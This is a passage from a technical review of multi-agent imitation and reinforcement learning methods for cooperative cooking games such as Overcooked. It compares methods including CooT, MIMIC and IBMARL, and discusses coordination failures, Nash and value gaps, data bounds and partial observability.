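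The main test was StarCraft combat with five or ten units per side. Each task had 4,096 expert games, roughly 250 times the number of human recordings for a typical kitchen. MIFQ won 49% to 63% of its battles, MAGAIL 1% to 41%, cloning 5% to 20%, and the expert 74% to 90%. On the dot tasks, MAGAIL did worse than cloning, including on the speaker-and-listener task where Song and colleagues had found the opposite. The two papers used different experts and different code, so it is unclear why their results differ. Implementation details are likely to matter a lot for adversarial imitation in a kitchen.

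### Inferring the partner's strategy

MAGAIL and MIFQ imitate a team as a whole and cannot adjust to an unfamiliar partner. In *Conditional Imitation Learning for Multi-Agent Games*, Shih, Ermon and Sadigh (2022) start from recordings of many different pairs. They treat one player in each pair as the partner and the other as the expert, and assume the expert has already worked out how that partner plays. The aim is to learn how experts respond to different partners, then watch a new partner and respond accordingly.

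With only about eight training pairs per kitchen, a flexible model would overfit. Shih and colleagues' answer is to assume that partners differ in only a few ways. One network, *g*₁, turns a pair's identity *y* into a short list of *r* numbers, the strategy. A second network, *g*₂, turns the state into a table with *r* rows and one column per action. Multiplying the two gives a score for each action, and the usual softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

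π(· | *s*, *y*) = softmax( *g*₁(*y*) × *g*₂(*s*) )

Each row of the table is like the advice of one imaginary cook, and the strategy determines how much weight each cook's advice gets. The number of rows is called the rank, and a low rank limits overfitting.

The state also records the player's role, so the same two networks predict both the partner's moves and the expert's. This lets the agent adapt to a new partner without any reward. It starts from a random strategy and adjusts only *g*₁ until the model predicts that partner's moves well. The agent's own play changes too, because the expert's role uses the same strategy numbers.

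Shih and colleagues tested this assumption in a toy game with 1,000 states and ten actions by fitting tables of increasing rank to 16 self-play agents. The error barely moved from rank 1 to rank 3 (38.4 to 37.9), dropped to 22.1 at rank 4 and then stayed flat, so four numbers captured most of what the model could capture about those agents. But the agents were copies of one algorithm with different random seeds, and people may well differ in more ways.

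The cooking experiments used the 76 human recordings from 2019, with 39 pairs for training and 37 for testing. They compared the new method with four others, including the "non-linear" method, which feeds a learned description of the partner into an ordinary network. The test partners were clones of the held-out players.

| Method | Mean score before adapting | After adapting |
|---|---|---|
| Low-rank strategies | 21 | 24 |
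| Multi-task learning | 23 | 21 |
| Non-linear partner description | 21 | 22 |
| Modular networks | 17 | 19 |
| Meta-learning | 7 | 9 |

The stated margins are about 2 points, so the top three methods are hard to tell apart. All of them made about one soup per game on average. Shih and colleagues attribute the low scores to the test clones, which perform poorly in unfamiliar states.

They also ran a study with 50 people in Counter Circuit. Each person played two 40-second games with each of the five agents in random order, and the agents adapted between the two games. The low-rank agent scored 26 in the second game, significantly more than any other agent (*p* < 0.05). The non-linear agent was the only other one to reach 20.

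This is decent evidence that the low-rank agent was the best of the five. It's weaker evidence about adaptation, because the people had also had a game to get used to the agent. 26 points is only a little more than one soup is worth.

### A clone with a lasting style

MIMIC, the diffusion-based clone from the previous section, also adds a hidden variable to the policy, but this variable, which Trivedi and colleagues call inner speech, describes the imitated player instead of the partner. The vision-language model receives eight recordings at a time as short animations and generates a phrase for each. The method converts each phrase into a vector *m*, which the second network learns to generate from the last *W* frames of a game. During training, the method adds random noise to the recorded actions, and the cloning network learns to predict that noise from the noisy action, the state and *m*.

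The loss is the squared error E‖ε̂ − ε‖², where ε is the added noise and ε̂ is the prediction. Training sometimes replaces *m* with zeros, so the clone can also act without it. In a game, the clone starts with *m* = 0, gets its first vector after a few steps, and gets a new one every *W* steps. In the best kitchen settings, *W* was between 50 and 200.

In Coordination Ring, the plain diffusion clone averaged 113 points with a human proxy, and MIMIC averaged 121. A version that can also use a vector describing the other cook reached 128.6. This version brought no gain in Cramped Room or Asymmetric Advantages, which makes sense if knowing the partner's habits matters most where the two cooks can block each other.

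Higher scores don't necessarily mean a better copy of human play. Trivedi and colleagues also measured how far each clone's mix of actions was from the mix in the recorded human play. MIMIC's was closer in Asymmetric Advantages (0.10, against 0.14 for the plain clone) but very slightly further away in Cramped Room and Coordination Ring. Someone who wants a stand-in for people, rather than just a strong cook, therefore has reason to look at more than the score.

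To see what the "inner speech" vectors meant, the researchers looked up the training phrase closest to each one. In their Cramped Room example, steps 100, 200, 300 and 400 all had the same phrase, about grabbing onions quickly and "prioritizing speed over precision". In Coordination Ring, one phrase about avoiding congestion came up at all five updates. In these examples, at least, *m* worked more like a fixed playing style than the moment-to-moment speech its name suggests.

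A user can also steer the agent by writing the first phrase. Trivedi and colleagues scored this only on a robot task, in which an arm pushes one box into line with another. A language model rated how well the motion matched the description, with averages between 3.8 and 4.4 out of 5. The same model had written the descriptions, so human ratings would be a useful check. It is unknown whether a MIMIC cook would follow an instruction such as "always go clockwise."

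The paper gives 125 to 130 points as the 2019 "gold standard" for Asymmetric Advantages, set by an agent that trained with the exact test partner. MIMIC (227.6) and the plain clone (215.8) both score far higher. A clone with no practice is unlikely to beat that agent by 85 points, so the scores probably come from different test conditions. If so, the comparison with the gold standard means little.

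### Learning from earlier games

Conditional imitation adjusts part of a network for each new partner. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, can adapt without changing its weights if its input includes the record of earlier games. Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2026) use this for teamwork in *CooT* (Coordination Transformer).

The demonstrators are trained agents. Wang and colleagues took 36 partners, most of them trained with peculiar preferences, such as a penalty for picking up dishes or a small bonus for standing still. Each partner had a counterpart that had learned a best response to it. From the games between them, they built training examples consisting of a context *C* (several complete games with one partner), a state *s* from another point in the data, and the best-response agent's action *â* in that state. The loss is the familiar one from cloning:

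*L* = −log *p*(*â* | *s*, *C*)

Predicting *â* well across all 36 partners requires identifying the partner's type from *C*. At test time, the context starts empty. The record of each game is added after it ends, and only the five most recent records are kept.

On each layout, the researchers tested CooT with ten to fifteen unfamiliar partners, playing 50 games in a row with each. The table compares CooT with a plain clone of the same best-response agents and with HSP, an agent trained by reinforcement learning to play with a varied group of partners. The last column gives CooT's score divided by the score of a best response to the same partner.

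| Layout | Clone | HSP | CooT | Share of best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 26 | 41 | 38 | 47% |
| Coordination Ring, several recipes | 9 | 29 | 46 | 50% |
| Counter Circuit | 11 | 21 | 28 | 30% |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 109 | 134 | 129 | 62% |
| Bothway Coordination | 99 | 55 | 102 | 96% |

CooT clearly outperforms both rival methods in two layouts, Counter Circuit and the ring with several recipes. In Counter Circuit, however, it still earns less than a third of what a partner-specific agent would. The plain clone is almost as good as CooT in Bothway Coordination, a variant of Forced Coordination in which both cooks can reach onions and pots, so the games in the context add little there.

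Wang and colleagues also swapped the partner partway through a series of games in Coordination Ring. CooT needed between one and six games, 3.7 on average, to return to its normal score with the new partner. The context holds five games, so the slowest recoveries took about as long as replacing all the old partner's games in it. CooT performed worse with longer contexts, which Wang and colleagues attribute to outdated games.

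In a study with 36 people, also in Coordination Ring, each participant played eight consecutive rounds with each of four agents. CooT averaged 63.5 points. MEP, another agent trained with a varied group of partners, averaged 53.0, the clone 51.0 and HSP 40.5. Half of the participants picked CooT as the best partner. The margins for CooT (±9.5) and MEP (±5.1) overlap, so CooT's lead in points is less certain than the participants' preference for it. HSP scored lower than the clone with people, although it had easily beaten the clone with artificial partners in this layout.

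Jing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, reach a much gloomier result with closely related methods. "Ad-hoc teamwork" means cooperating with a stranger without agreeing on anything beforehand. Their benchmark, ICRL4AHT, uses OvercookedV2 and tests two general recipes for learning from context. Both train a transformer to predict the next action from the history, and they differ in the data:

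- Algorithm Distillation (AD) uses the complete learning history of other agents, from their first random games to expert play. The transformer is supposed to pick up the process of improving.
- The Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), on which CooT is based, uses the expert's action as the target. It is supposed to recognise the situation and act well straight away.

One test track pairs the agents with unfamiliar teammates, and the other puts them in unfamiliar kitchens. On both tracks, AD and DPT often scored below simple random baselines, and their scores didn't rise as they gathered experience. Jing and colleagues varied the length of the context and whether it included the teammate's actions, and concluded that neither explains the failure.

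Differences in the test partners are one likely reason that CooT works while its parent method does worse than chance. CooT's test partners were new, but they came from the same kind of training as those in its data. ICRL4AHT trains with partners that learned by reinforcement learning and tests with partners that follow hand-written rules. Its kitchens are also harder, because OvercookedV2 hides part of the kitchen, changes the recipe after every delivery and deducts points for wrong soups. The deductions could also help explain the scores below random, since an agent that wanders about mostly avoids them. Until someone runs CooT itself on ICRL4AHT, its results are evidence that it can adapt to new partners of a familiar kind, but not much more.

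### Adding a known reward

The score is known in a cooking game, so a team can surpass its demonstrator. *Imitation Bootstrapped Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* presents IBMARL, which first trains clones by round-robin recording and freezes them. It then gives each agent a second policy that learns by reinforcement.

At every step of training, each agent has two proposals, one from its clone and one from its learning policy. With *N* agents, this makes 2ᴺ possible joint moves. For two cooks there are four: both follow the clones, both follow the learning policies, or one of each. A group of critics, networks that estimate future reward from everyone's observations and actions, scores each joint move **a**:

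*Q̄*(**o**, **a**) = Σᵢ minₖ *Q̄*ᵢᵏ(**o**, **a**)

Each agent *i* has several critics *k*, and the method takes the lowest estimate from a random subset of them to guard against overestimation. The team usually plays the highest-scoring joint move, with some randomness for exploration. A joint move can combine actions from the clone and the learning policy, so one agent can switch to its learning policy while its teammate still relies on the clone. The critics' training targets assume the same kind of choice at the next step, so a good clone raises the estimates from the start.

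The critics need to see everything, so they can't come along when the agents have to act separately. The learning policies must therefore absorb whatever was good about the clones. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee this, because it only makes small changes around what a policy already does. IBMARL adds a penalty to the loss for the learning policies π, where μ stands for the clones:

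*L* = −E[ *Q*_tot(**o**, π(**o**)) ] + α*Q̂* E[ *g*(**o**) ‖π(**o**) − μ(**o**)‖² ]

*Q*_tot is the critics' total estimate for the team, α sets the strength of the penalty, and *Q̂* scales it to the size of the rewards. The interesting part is the gate *g*:

*g*(**o**) = σ( [ *Q̄*(**o**, μ(**o**)) − *Q̄*(**o**, π(**o**)) ] / β )

Here σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and β sets how sharply the gate reacts. If the critics rate the clones' move higher by 2β, the gate is 0.88 and pulls the policies strongly towards the clones. If they rate it lower by 2β, the gate is 0.12 and the policies are mostly free to differ from the clones. A clone's flaws therefore have less influence where the critics rate another move higher.

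The tests used the same four simulated robot tasks as the round-robin work. IBMARL outperformed its clones on all four and the demonstrator on two. It outperformed the clones 2.6 to 4.2 times faster than other methods that learn from demonstrations and rewards on navigation, and 2.8 times faster on steering a linked mass. On the other two tasks, balancing and pushing a package, none of the other methods outperformed the clones. When a real person demonstrated the linked-mass task, IBMARL was more than twice as fast as the best alternative.

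Using IBMARL in Overcooked would require replacing the squared distance with a loss for discrete actions, as with round-robin cloning. The shortlist of proposals would also matter less, since the critics could score all 36 joint actions. The head start from imitation should carry over. The first delivery takes dozens of correct steps, which random exploration seldom strings together, but even mediocre clones would make some deliveries from which the critics could learn a delivery's value. However, IBMARL trains a fixed team, so it doesn't prepare a cook to work with an unfamiliar partner.

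### Which methods have met in a kitchen

| Method | Data needed | Use of the task's reward | Cooking game in the original tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGAIL | Expert team play, practice in a simulator | None | No |
| MIFQ | Expert team play, practice in a simulator | None | No |
| Conditional imitation | Play by many pairs, then the new partner's moves | None | Five layouts; people in one |
| MIMIC | Human play with images, generated descriptions | None in the training loss | Three layouts |
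| CooT | Games between varied partners and their best responses | Trains the demonstrators | Five layouts; people in one |
| AD and DPT | Learning histories (AD) or expert actions (DPT) | Trains the source agents; appears in the context | OvercookedV2 |
| IBMARL | One person's demonstrations, practice in a simulator | Trains the critics | No |

Few studies compare these methods directly. Bui and colleagues compared MIFQ with MAGAIL, but not in a cooking game. Jing and colleagues tested AD and DPT in the same kitchens. The studies of conditional imitation, MIMIC, and CooT each used other baselines, mostly plain behavioral cloning and reinforcement learning methods.

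The scores can't be compared fairly, even on layouts the studies share. All three studies used Asymmetric Advantages, where MIMIC averaged 228 points and CooT 129, but MIMIC played with a proxy trained on human recordings and CooT with artificial agents that had odd preferences. The studies with people used different kitchens: Counter Circuit for conditional imitation and Coordination Ring for CooT. A fair ranking would require testing all three methods on the same layouts, with the same partners and episode length, alongside a well-tuned plain clone.

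## What a shared reward teaches and what it hides

Suppose researchers record 100 pairs of cooks in Coordination Ring. Fifty pairs always circle clockwise, the other fifty always circle anticlockwise, and both cooks in a pair set off at the same moment. Each clone learns to go clockwise half the time, but cloning the cooks separately loses the link between their choices, as it did for the cooks who met head-on in a corridor.

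| Directions | Recorded pairs | Separate clones |
|---|---|---|
| Both clockwise | 50% | 25% |
| Both anticlockwise | 50% | 25% |
| Opposite | 0% | 50% |

A team that always matched now matches half the time, even though each clone copies its own player perfectly.

This problem does not show up in the training loss. Each clone assigns a probability of 0.5 to the recorded direction, for a loss of 0.69, and no model of one cook's move can do better from that starting position. The two losses add up to 1.39, while a single model of the joint move would have a loss of only 0.69, because it only has to predict which of two matched moves occurred. The difference measures how much one cook's choice reveals about the other's, and separate cloning discards that information. Researchers can make the same comparison on held-out recordings before they test any clone in the game.

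Clones can avoid the problem if one cook moves first. If the first clone heads clockwise, the second does too, because the second cook did so in every recording that looked like this. Simultaneous starts are fairly rare, because people stand still at most steps. If each cook sets off with a probability of 35% per step, independently of the other, they start together about 21% of the time. Half of those starts are mismatched, so the clones match in about 89% of games instead of 50%.

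This repair works only if the clone's inputs show the partner's move, which they may not if part of the kitchen is hidden. A clone without memory must also be able to tell the agreed direction from each later state, for example from the way the cooks are facing. If the clones do set off in opposite directions, they are in a situation that does not appear in the recordings.

Some methods model the dependence directly. *Imitation Learning of Correlated Policies in Stackelberg Games* (2025) describes a policy πⁱ(*a*ⁱ | *s*, *a*⁻ⁱ), where *a*⁻ⁱ stands for the other players' actions. Since an agent can't see a simultaneous move, *Multi-Agent Interactions Modeling with Correlated Policies* (2020) has each agent learn a model of the others and average over its predictions. In the ring, each agent predicts that its partner will go clockwise 50% of the time, so its own averaged policy also goes clockwise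 50% of the time. Modelling the partner can help during training, but it can't ensure that two simultaneous choices match.

A shared signal can coordinate the two cooks. Tang and colleagues study a mediator that learns the distribution of joint moves from the recordings, samples one, and privately tells each player its part. Such a mediator would always send both cooks the same way round. But like any model of joint moves, it needs control over both players.

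### Who earned the points

The shared reward does not reveal which cook failed when a team scores badly, or which one worked when it scores well. Working out each player's part in a common result is known as credit assignment. A natural measure is to replace one cook with an idle one and see how far the score falls:

contribution of cook 1 = *J*(π¹, π²) − *J*(idle, π²)

Suppose a strong partner earns 200 points alone in Cramped Room and 210 with a clone, so the clone contributes 10 points. Another clone might get in the way and lower the total to 190, a contribution of −10. Reporting only the team scores of 210 and 190 would make both clones look like decent players.

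The measure counts the same points twice in Forced Coordination, where a cook with an idle partner scores nothing. If the team scores 160, each cook's contribution is 160, and the two add up to twice the team's score. Both cooks were necessary, so there is no unique way to divide the score. Counting onions and deliveries gives more detail but misses useful acts such as stepping out of the way.

Reinforcement learning faces the same difficulty at every step. Both cooks receive the reward for a delivery, even if one of them was walking into a wall. Over many games, a learner can discover which of its moves tend to precede deliveries, but whether a delivery follows also depends on what its partner was doing. Some algorithms therefore compare the estimated value of a cook's move with the average value of its alternatives, keeping the partner's move fixed.

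### Settling for a safe plan

An early partner's clumsiness can also teach a learner the wrong lesson. In the "penalty game", two players each pick one of three options without talking, and both receive the payoff shown:

| | Partner picks A | Partner picks B | Partner picks C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pick A** | 10 | 0 | −25 |
| **Pick B** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Pick C** | −25 | 0 | 10 |

The pair scores highest when both pick A or both pick C. At the start of training, however, the partner picks at random, so A and C each average −5 and B averages 0.67. A learner that follows these averages moves towards B, and so does its partner. Once both play B, neither can improve the score by changing alone.

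This failure is called relative overgeneralisation. In *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested three standard algorithms on 25 rounds of the penalty game. All three scored 50, or 2 points per round, whenever the penalty was 25 or more. With no penalty, A and C have the higher averages from the start, and all three algorithms scored the maximum of 250.

Zhao and colleagues' remedy changes one line of the algorithm. Ordinary training estimates the "advantage" of each move, meaning how much better it turned out than expected, and makes moves with negative advantages less likely. Their version sets negative advantages to zero. In the table above, the average payoff over all nine cells is −3.1. Relative to that, A has an average advantage of −1.9 and B of 3.8, so ordinary training favours B. Setting the negative values to zero stops the partner's bad choices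 from lowering A's average, which rises to 5.4, while B's stays at 3.8. This version scored 250 at every penalty level.

In Overcooked, the same change matched or improved on the standard algorithms in all six layouts tested. The inferior plan is clearest in the Random3 layout, where HAPPO, one of the standard algorithms, consistently learned to leave the deliveries to one agent. Zhao and colleagues' agents learned to walk in a circle and delivered faster.

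The matrix game is strong evidence for the mechanism because anyone can check the payoffs. The kitchen result is weaker evidence, because Zhao and colleagues only speculate that relative overgeneralisation explains it, and a version that reduced negative advantages by just a fifth did as well in Random3 as one that removed them. The method could also mislead a learner in a game with random rewards, where a bad move sometimes gets a good result by chance.

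Recordings of a good team can let a learner skip this search, because they show both halves of the better plan together. This benefit disappears if the "experts" are agents that have settled on the safe plan. Their clones will copy that plan, and the result will look perfect when compared with the expert's score.

### The value gap and the Nash gap

Theorists use two quantities to judge an imitated team. The value gap is the return lost against the expert team π_E:

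ValueGap(π) = *J*(π_E) − *J*(π)

The Nash gap is the most that one player could gain by changing policy alone:

NashGap(π) = maxᵢ max_π′ *J*(π′, π⁻ⁱ) − *J*(π)

Here π⁻ⁱ is the policy of the player who doesn't change. A team with a Nash gap of zero is in a Nash equilibrium, where each policy is a best response to the other. With separate rewards, both definitions use each player's own return and take the largest gap.

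Both cooks share one reward, so a player who gains by changing strategy raises the score for both. A large Nash gap in a cooking game therefore means the pair could have scored higher, whereas in a competitive game it means an opponent can exploit the strategy.

When all players share a reward and the expert team earns *J*\*, the highest return any team can earn, the Nash gap can't exceed the value gap.

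1. If one cook changes policy, the result (π′, π⁻ⁱ) is still a team, so it earns at most *J*\*.
2. The expert team is optimal, so *J*(π_E) = *J*\*.
3. Therefore *J*(π′, π⁻ⁱ) ≤ *J*(π_E). Subtracting *J*(π) from both sides gives NashGap(π) ≤ ValueGap(π).

If the optimal team earns 260 points and its clones earn 180, no change by one cook alone can add more than 80.

The inequality doesn't work in reverse, so a small Nash gap doesn't guarantee a small value gap. Two players who both pick B in the penalty game have a Nash gap of zero and a value gap of 8 points per round. The same happens with the clones in the ring if a match gives a reward of 1, a mismatch gives 0 and nobody can correct a mistake. The recorded pairs get 1 and the clones get 0.5, so the value gap is 0.5. But the Nash gap is zero, because a cook whose partner chooses at random gets 0.5 whatever it does.

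Human experts are rarely optimal, and then the proof fails at the second step. What remains is

NashGap(π) ≤ [*J*\* − *J*(π_E)] + ValueGap(π)

The term in brackets is the expert's own shortfall. If people earn 160 in a kitchen where 260 is possible, clones that also earn 160 have a value gap of zero, but one cook might still be able to raise the score by as much as 100 points.

Tang and colleagues' example of a perfect copy that fails in unrecorded states is an extreme case of this. The players in their game share one reward. Both experts choose action 1 at the start, which leads to a path without rewards, so the expert team earns nothing. If player 1 chooses action 2 instead, the game reaches a state that no recording contains. If player 1 then chooses action 2 again and player 2 chooses action 1, the team earns a reward at nearly every step. The expert player 2 would choose action 3 there,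 which blocks the path to those rewards, so neither expert can improve the score alone. The learned player 2 happens to choose action 1, so the learned player 1 could earn the rewards by switching to action 2. For an episode of *H* steps, the learned team has a value gap of zero and a Nash gap of *H* − 2, or 398 in a game of 400 steps.

By the usual standard, the learned team has failed to reproduce the expert's equilibrium, but a cook would find it easier to improve than the expert team. A large Nash gap should therefore be interpreted differently in a shared-reward game than in a contest.

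Neither gap measures how well the clones play with a new partner. Suppose the experts always go clockwise and the clones copy them exactly. If that plan is optimal, both gaps are zero, but a stranger who keeps going anticlockwise can still reduce the score to zero. The Nash gap measures how much one player's best change could raise the score, whereas a stranger's change may lower it.

### How much data cloning needs

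Even the value gap is hard to bound in practice. *Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) gives the standard bound for *n* players, ValueGap ≤ *n*ε/(1 − γ)². Each clone's error is the sum of the differences between its action probabilities and the expert's, averaged over the states the expert visits, and ε is the largest of these errors. The bound is zero when every clone is a perfect copy.

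With two cooks and γ = 0.99, the bound on the gap is 20,000ε. A clone that departs from a consistent expert 1% of the time has ε = 0.02, which makes the bound 400. With rewards between −1 and 1, the largest possible gap is 200, so the bound gives no useful guarantee for clones that are 99% accurate.

The result also assumes that the experts choose independently of each other given the state. The pooled recordings from the ring violate that assumption, and the value gap is half the return even though each clone has zero error. The theory therefore doesn't cover a dataset that mixes pairs with different conventions unless the state reveals which convention a pair is using. Tang and colleagues avoid this problem by cloning the joint move, and their bound grows with the square of the episode length.

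Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Equilibria from Data*, worked out how many recordings cloning needs for a small Nash gap. For *N* recordings, a set of states *S* and at most *A* actions per player, the gap is, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, no larger than

*C* × 8/(1 − γ)² × √( |*S*| *A* log²(2|*S*|/δ) / *N* )

Halving the gap therefore takes four times as many recordings. The coefficient *C* reflects how well the recordings cover the states that matter. In the calculation, one player switches to a best response against the other's clone and then plays with the other expert. Each state has a ratio of how often this pair reaches it to how often the original experts do. *C* is the largest ratio for one player's switch plus the largest for the other's. Its lowest possible value is 2, and it is infinite if either switch leads to a state that the experts never visit.

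For a kitchen with only 10,000 states, six actions, γ = 0.99 and the best possible *C*, the formula requires more than 10¹⁷ recordings to guarantee a Nash gap of at most one point with 95% probability, where each soup is worth one point. The 2019 dataset has 12 to 17 recordings per layout. The formula gives a worst-case guarantee, and clones do serve soups after learning from far fewer recordings, so it can't be used to choose the size of a kitchen dataset.

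Freihaut and colleagues prove that when *C* is infinite, for any method that learns only from recordings, there is a game in which no amount of data narrows the gap, even if the method is given the rules of the game. Asking the expert what to do in new situations removes this problem. One of their algorithms that does this needs 16 times as many questions to halve the gap, as well as a procedure that computes best responses. Another doesn't need that procedure but needs 256 times as many questions to halve the gap.

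Good features can reduce the need for coverage. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (Viano, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) replaces *C* with a coefficient that compares features instead of exact states. An unrecorded state is then less of a problem if its features resemble those of recorded ones. The hand-made inputs of the 2019 clones rely on the same idea. But features can also omit details the clone needs. If every state has the same features, the coefficient reaches its minimum, but the clone can't tell a full pot from an empty one.

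These data requirements come mainly from two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Freihaut and colleagues and Viano and colleagues both present their main results for such games, with extensions to other games in their appendices. The 2026 experiments use Tic-Tac-Toe and Connect4, where an algorithm that queries the expert clearly beat plain cloning.

Some of the hard cases involve teams. Bergerault and colleagues reuse Tang and colleagues' shared-reward game, in which the expert team earns nothing. They also construct a cooperative game in which a learned team visits every state exactly as often as the experts do but chooses different actions. The experts average 2/3 of a point per step, while the learned team loses a point per step. So it is not enough to copy where the cooks go without also copying what they do there.

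Neither example contradicts the inequality for optimal teams, because the expert in the first is far from optimal and the value gap in the second is large too. In a kitchen with a shared reward and a near-optimal expert, a small value gap ensures a small Nash gap, without the extra coverage that competitive games require. Applying this result to ordinary human players requires an estimate of how far they fall short of the best possible score.

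Bergerault and colleagues also find that the Nash gap is at most 2*n*ε/(1 − γ)² in the favourable case where each expert's policy is the best choice whatever the others do. Coordination Ring isn't such a case, because the best direction to move depends on the partner.

### Was the expert trying to make soup?

Everything above assumes that the expert's goal is to score points. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* drops that assumption. Its method, Hidden-Utility Self-Play (the HSP from the CooT study), trains an agent to pursue the real score alongside partners that each pursue a hidden reward.

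The motivating example is a layout called Distant Tomato. The cooks can make onion or tomato soup, but the tomatoes are far away, and a mixed soup earns nothing. Agents trained by self-play on the real score all learned to make onion soup. An agent that had practised only with them kept ruining a partner's tomato soup by adding onions, so it would work very badly with a person who prefers tomatoes.

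HSP builds its training partners as follows:

1. List events in the game, such as picking up an onion or delivering a soup.
2. Give each event a random weight. The hidden reward at each step is the sum of the weights of the events that occur.
3. Train a partner to maximise this hidden reward alongside a teammate that maximises the real score.
4. Repeat with new weights, then discard partners whose event counts are too similar to those of others.
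5. Train the final agent to earn the real score with the partners that remain.

In example games with a scripted cook who only puts tomatoes in pots, HSP scored 300 points and three rival methods scored 0, 0 and 20. The script was practically designed to expose the rivals' weakness, so the size of that lead is weak evidence about ordinary play. The study also included 60 volunteers, split into groups for five layouts. HSP's scores were similar to its rivals' in Asymmetric Advantages and Coordination Ring and significantly higher in Counter Circuit, where it passed onions across the counter more often.

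The theory behind HSP includes a proof that, for any fixed policy, some hidden reward can account for it. Hidden rewards are therefore a flexible way to generate partners, but they are poor evidence about motives, because a reward for walking fits a cook who walks in circles out of confusion as well as one who likes walking.

A more specific motive is avoiding effort. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, give each player the shared reward minus a private cost, *u*ᵢ = *R* − *c*ᵢ. In their simplest example, both players receive 1 if at least one of them works, and working costs 0.4. A lone worker gets 0.6 and the idle partner gets 1. Neither gains by changing alone, so this free-riding is an equilibrium. If idle players from two different teams were paired, they would earn nothing.

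The same thing happened in a simplified kitchen where agents received 1 point for picking up an onion and 10 for putting it in a pot. Each agent lost 0.2 points for moving and 2 for a collision. With standard training, one agent always learned to avoid moving while its partner did the work. The team's return was high, but pairing free-riders from different training runs revealed the problem.

Qu and colleagues' solution is to make agents cautious about their partners. During training, each agent faces an imaginary version of its partner that tries to lower the agent's reward but pays a penalty for straying from the partner's real behaviour. A parameter τ sets how cautious the agent is. For a partner policy *q*, the agent values an action at

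−(1/τ) log E_q[ exp(−τ*u*) ]

Suppose the partner works 90% of the time. Staying idle then gives an average reward of 0.9 and working gives 0.6, so an ordinary agent stays idle. With τ = 10, the cautious value of staying idle is 0.23, but working still gives a certain 0.6, so a cautious agent works.

In the simplified kitchen, free-riding disappeared as τ increased. The cautious agents also scored higher than the ordinary ones, and their scores held up with unfamiliar partners. In a game of tag, caution slightly lowered the score with familiar partners. Qu and colleagues added a penalty for moving, so the experiment doesn't show that agents free-ride for this reason in standard Overcooked, which has no such penalty. But pressing keys takes people some effort, so a low-paid participant may well leave the work to the other player, and a clone would copy that behavior.

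Recordings of one pair can't settle which motive is at work. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, study this problem with a model in which people care about each other's rewards. For two cooks, the first one's total reward is

*R*₁ = *r*₁ + λ₁*r*₂

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are what each cook personally enjoys and λ₁ is the first cook's altruism. At λ = 0 the cook is selfish, and at λ = −1 the cook dislikes the partner's success as much as they like their own. If both cooks have λ = 1, their total rewards are identical and the game has a shared reward.

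A cook who keeps passing onions to a partner who loves filling pots may enjoy handling onions or may want to please the partner. Pairing the same cook with someone who cares only about delivering soups helps separate the two explanations. If the cook still passes onions, the cook probably likes handling them, whereas a switch to fetching dishes probably means the cook is being helpful.

Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that one can identify agents' personal rewards up to a constant by watching them in several groups, as long as the groups differ enough in how they play. Adding one participant to a pair may be enough, since three people can form three different pairs. In tests that included an Overcooked scenario with antisocial chefs, the approach could also generate behaviour at levels of altruism that the recordings didn't contain. Methods that failed to separate altruism from personal rewards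 sometimes produced hostile agents when they were meant to produce altruistic ones.

The model assumes that players know what their partners enjoy, which is doubtful for strangers who meet online for a few minutes. It also assumes that a person is equally altruistic towards everyone. Still, the need for several groups means that anyone collecting demonstrations should have each participant play with at least two different partners and store an identifier that links the recordings.

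## Imitation when players see only part of the kitchen

The original Overcooked-AI shows both cooks the whole kitchen, so it can't test how well imitation works when information is hidden. Gessler and colleagues built OvercookedV2 so that one cook knows things the other has to find out.

### A signal that disappears

Suppose a kitchen stocks onions and broccoli, and each soup takes three of one or the other. A screen shows which soup to make, and the recipe changes at random after every delivery. The correct soup earns 20 points and the wrong one loses 20. Only one player, the guide, can see the screen. The guide steps left for onion soup or right for broccoli soup, then walks out of sight. The other player, the cook, sees this move, walks six steps to the ingredients and picks the correct one every time, so the pair earns 20 points per delivery.

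A clone of the cook that receives only the current view can't tell which recipe to make when it reaches the dispensers, because the guide is gone and the view is the same for both recipes. The cook takes an onion here in half the recordings, so the clone learns to take an onion half the time. It averages 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × (−20) = 0 points per delivery. If the screen showed onion soup 60% of the time, a clone that always picked the more likely ingredient would still average only 4 points.

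This assumes that the clone can see the pot on its later trips. In the recordings, a pot with one onion always gets two more, so the clone finishes the soup it started. Seeing the pot can therefore partly replace memory. If the pot is out of view from the dispensers, the clone has to guess three times, so it makes the right soup one time in eight and averages −15 points.

With enough data, a clone ends up averaging the expert's choices over all the situations that look the same to it:

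π(*a* | *o*) = Σ_h P(*h* | *o*) π_E(*a* | *h*)

Here *o* is what the clone sees, *h* is everything the expert knew, and π_E is the expert's policy. The averaging does no harm if the hidden details don't affect the expert's choice. If they do, the loss at that step can't fall below a floor, which is 0.69 when two actions are equally likely given *o*. One such choice every 40 steps adds only 0.017 to the average loss per step, even though it keeps the team from scoring any points.

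### Three causes of the same zero

When players see only part of the kitchen, a clone can score zero because the expert saw more than the clone does, because the clone has no memory, or because the signal was a private convention. Each cause needs a different remedy.

A clone that sees only nearby cells may be trained on recordings of a person who could see the whole map, including the recipe. A longer memory can't help the clone if it never received the recipe in any form. Having the expert label more situations, as DAgger does, doesn't help either, because the labels still depend on information the clone can't see. An expert who can already see everything also has no reason to walk over to the recipe screen, so the recordings never show how to find out the recipe. The simplest fix is to give the expert the same limited view as the clone during recording.

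If the clone did see the guide's step, it needs a memory long enough to retain it. Adding the last five views to its input wouldn't be enough, because the signal came six steps earlier. A recurrent network, which carries information forward from step to step, could in principle keep the signal for the whole delivery.

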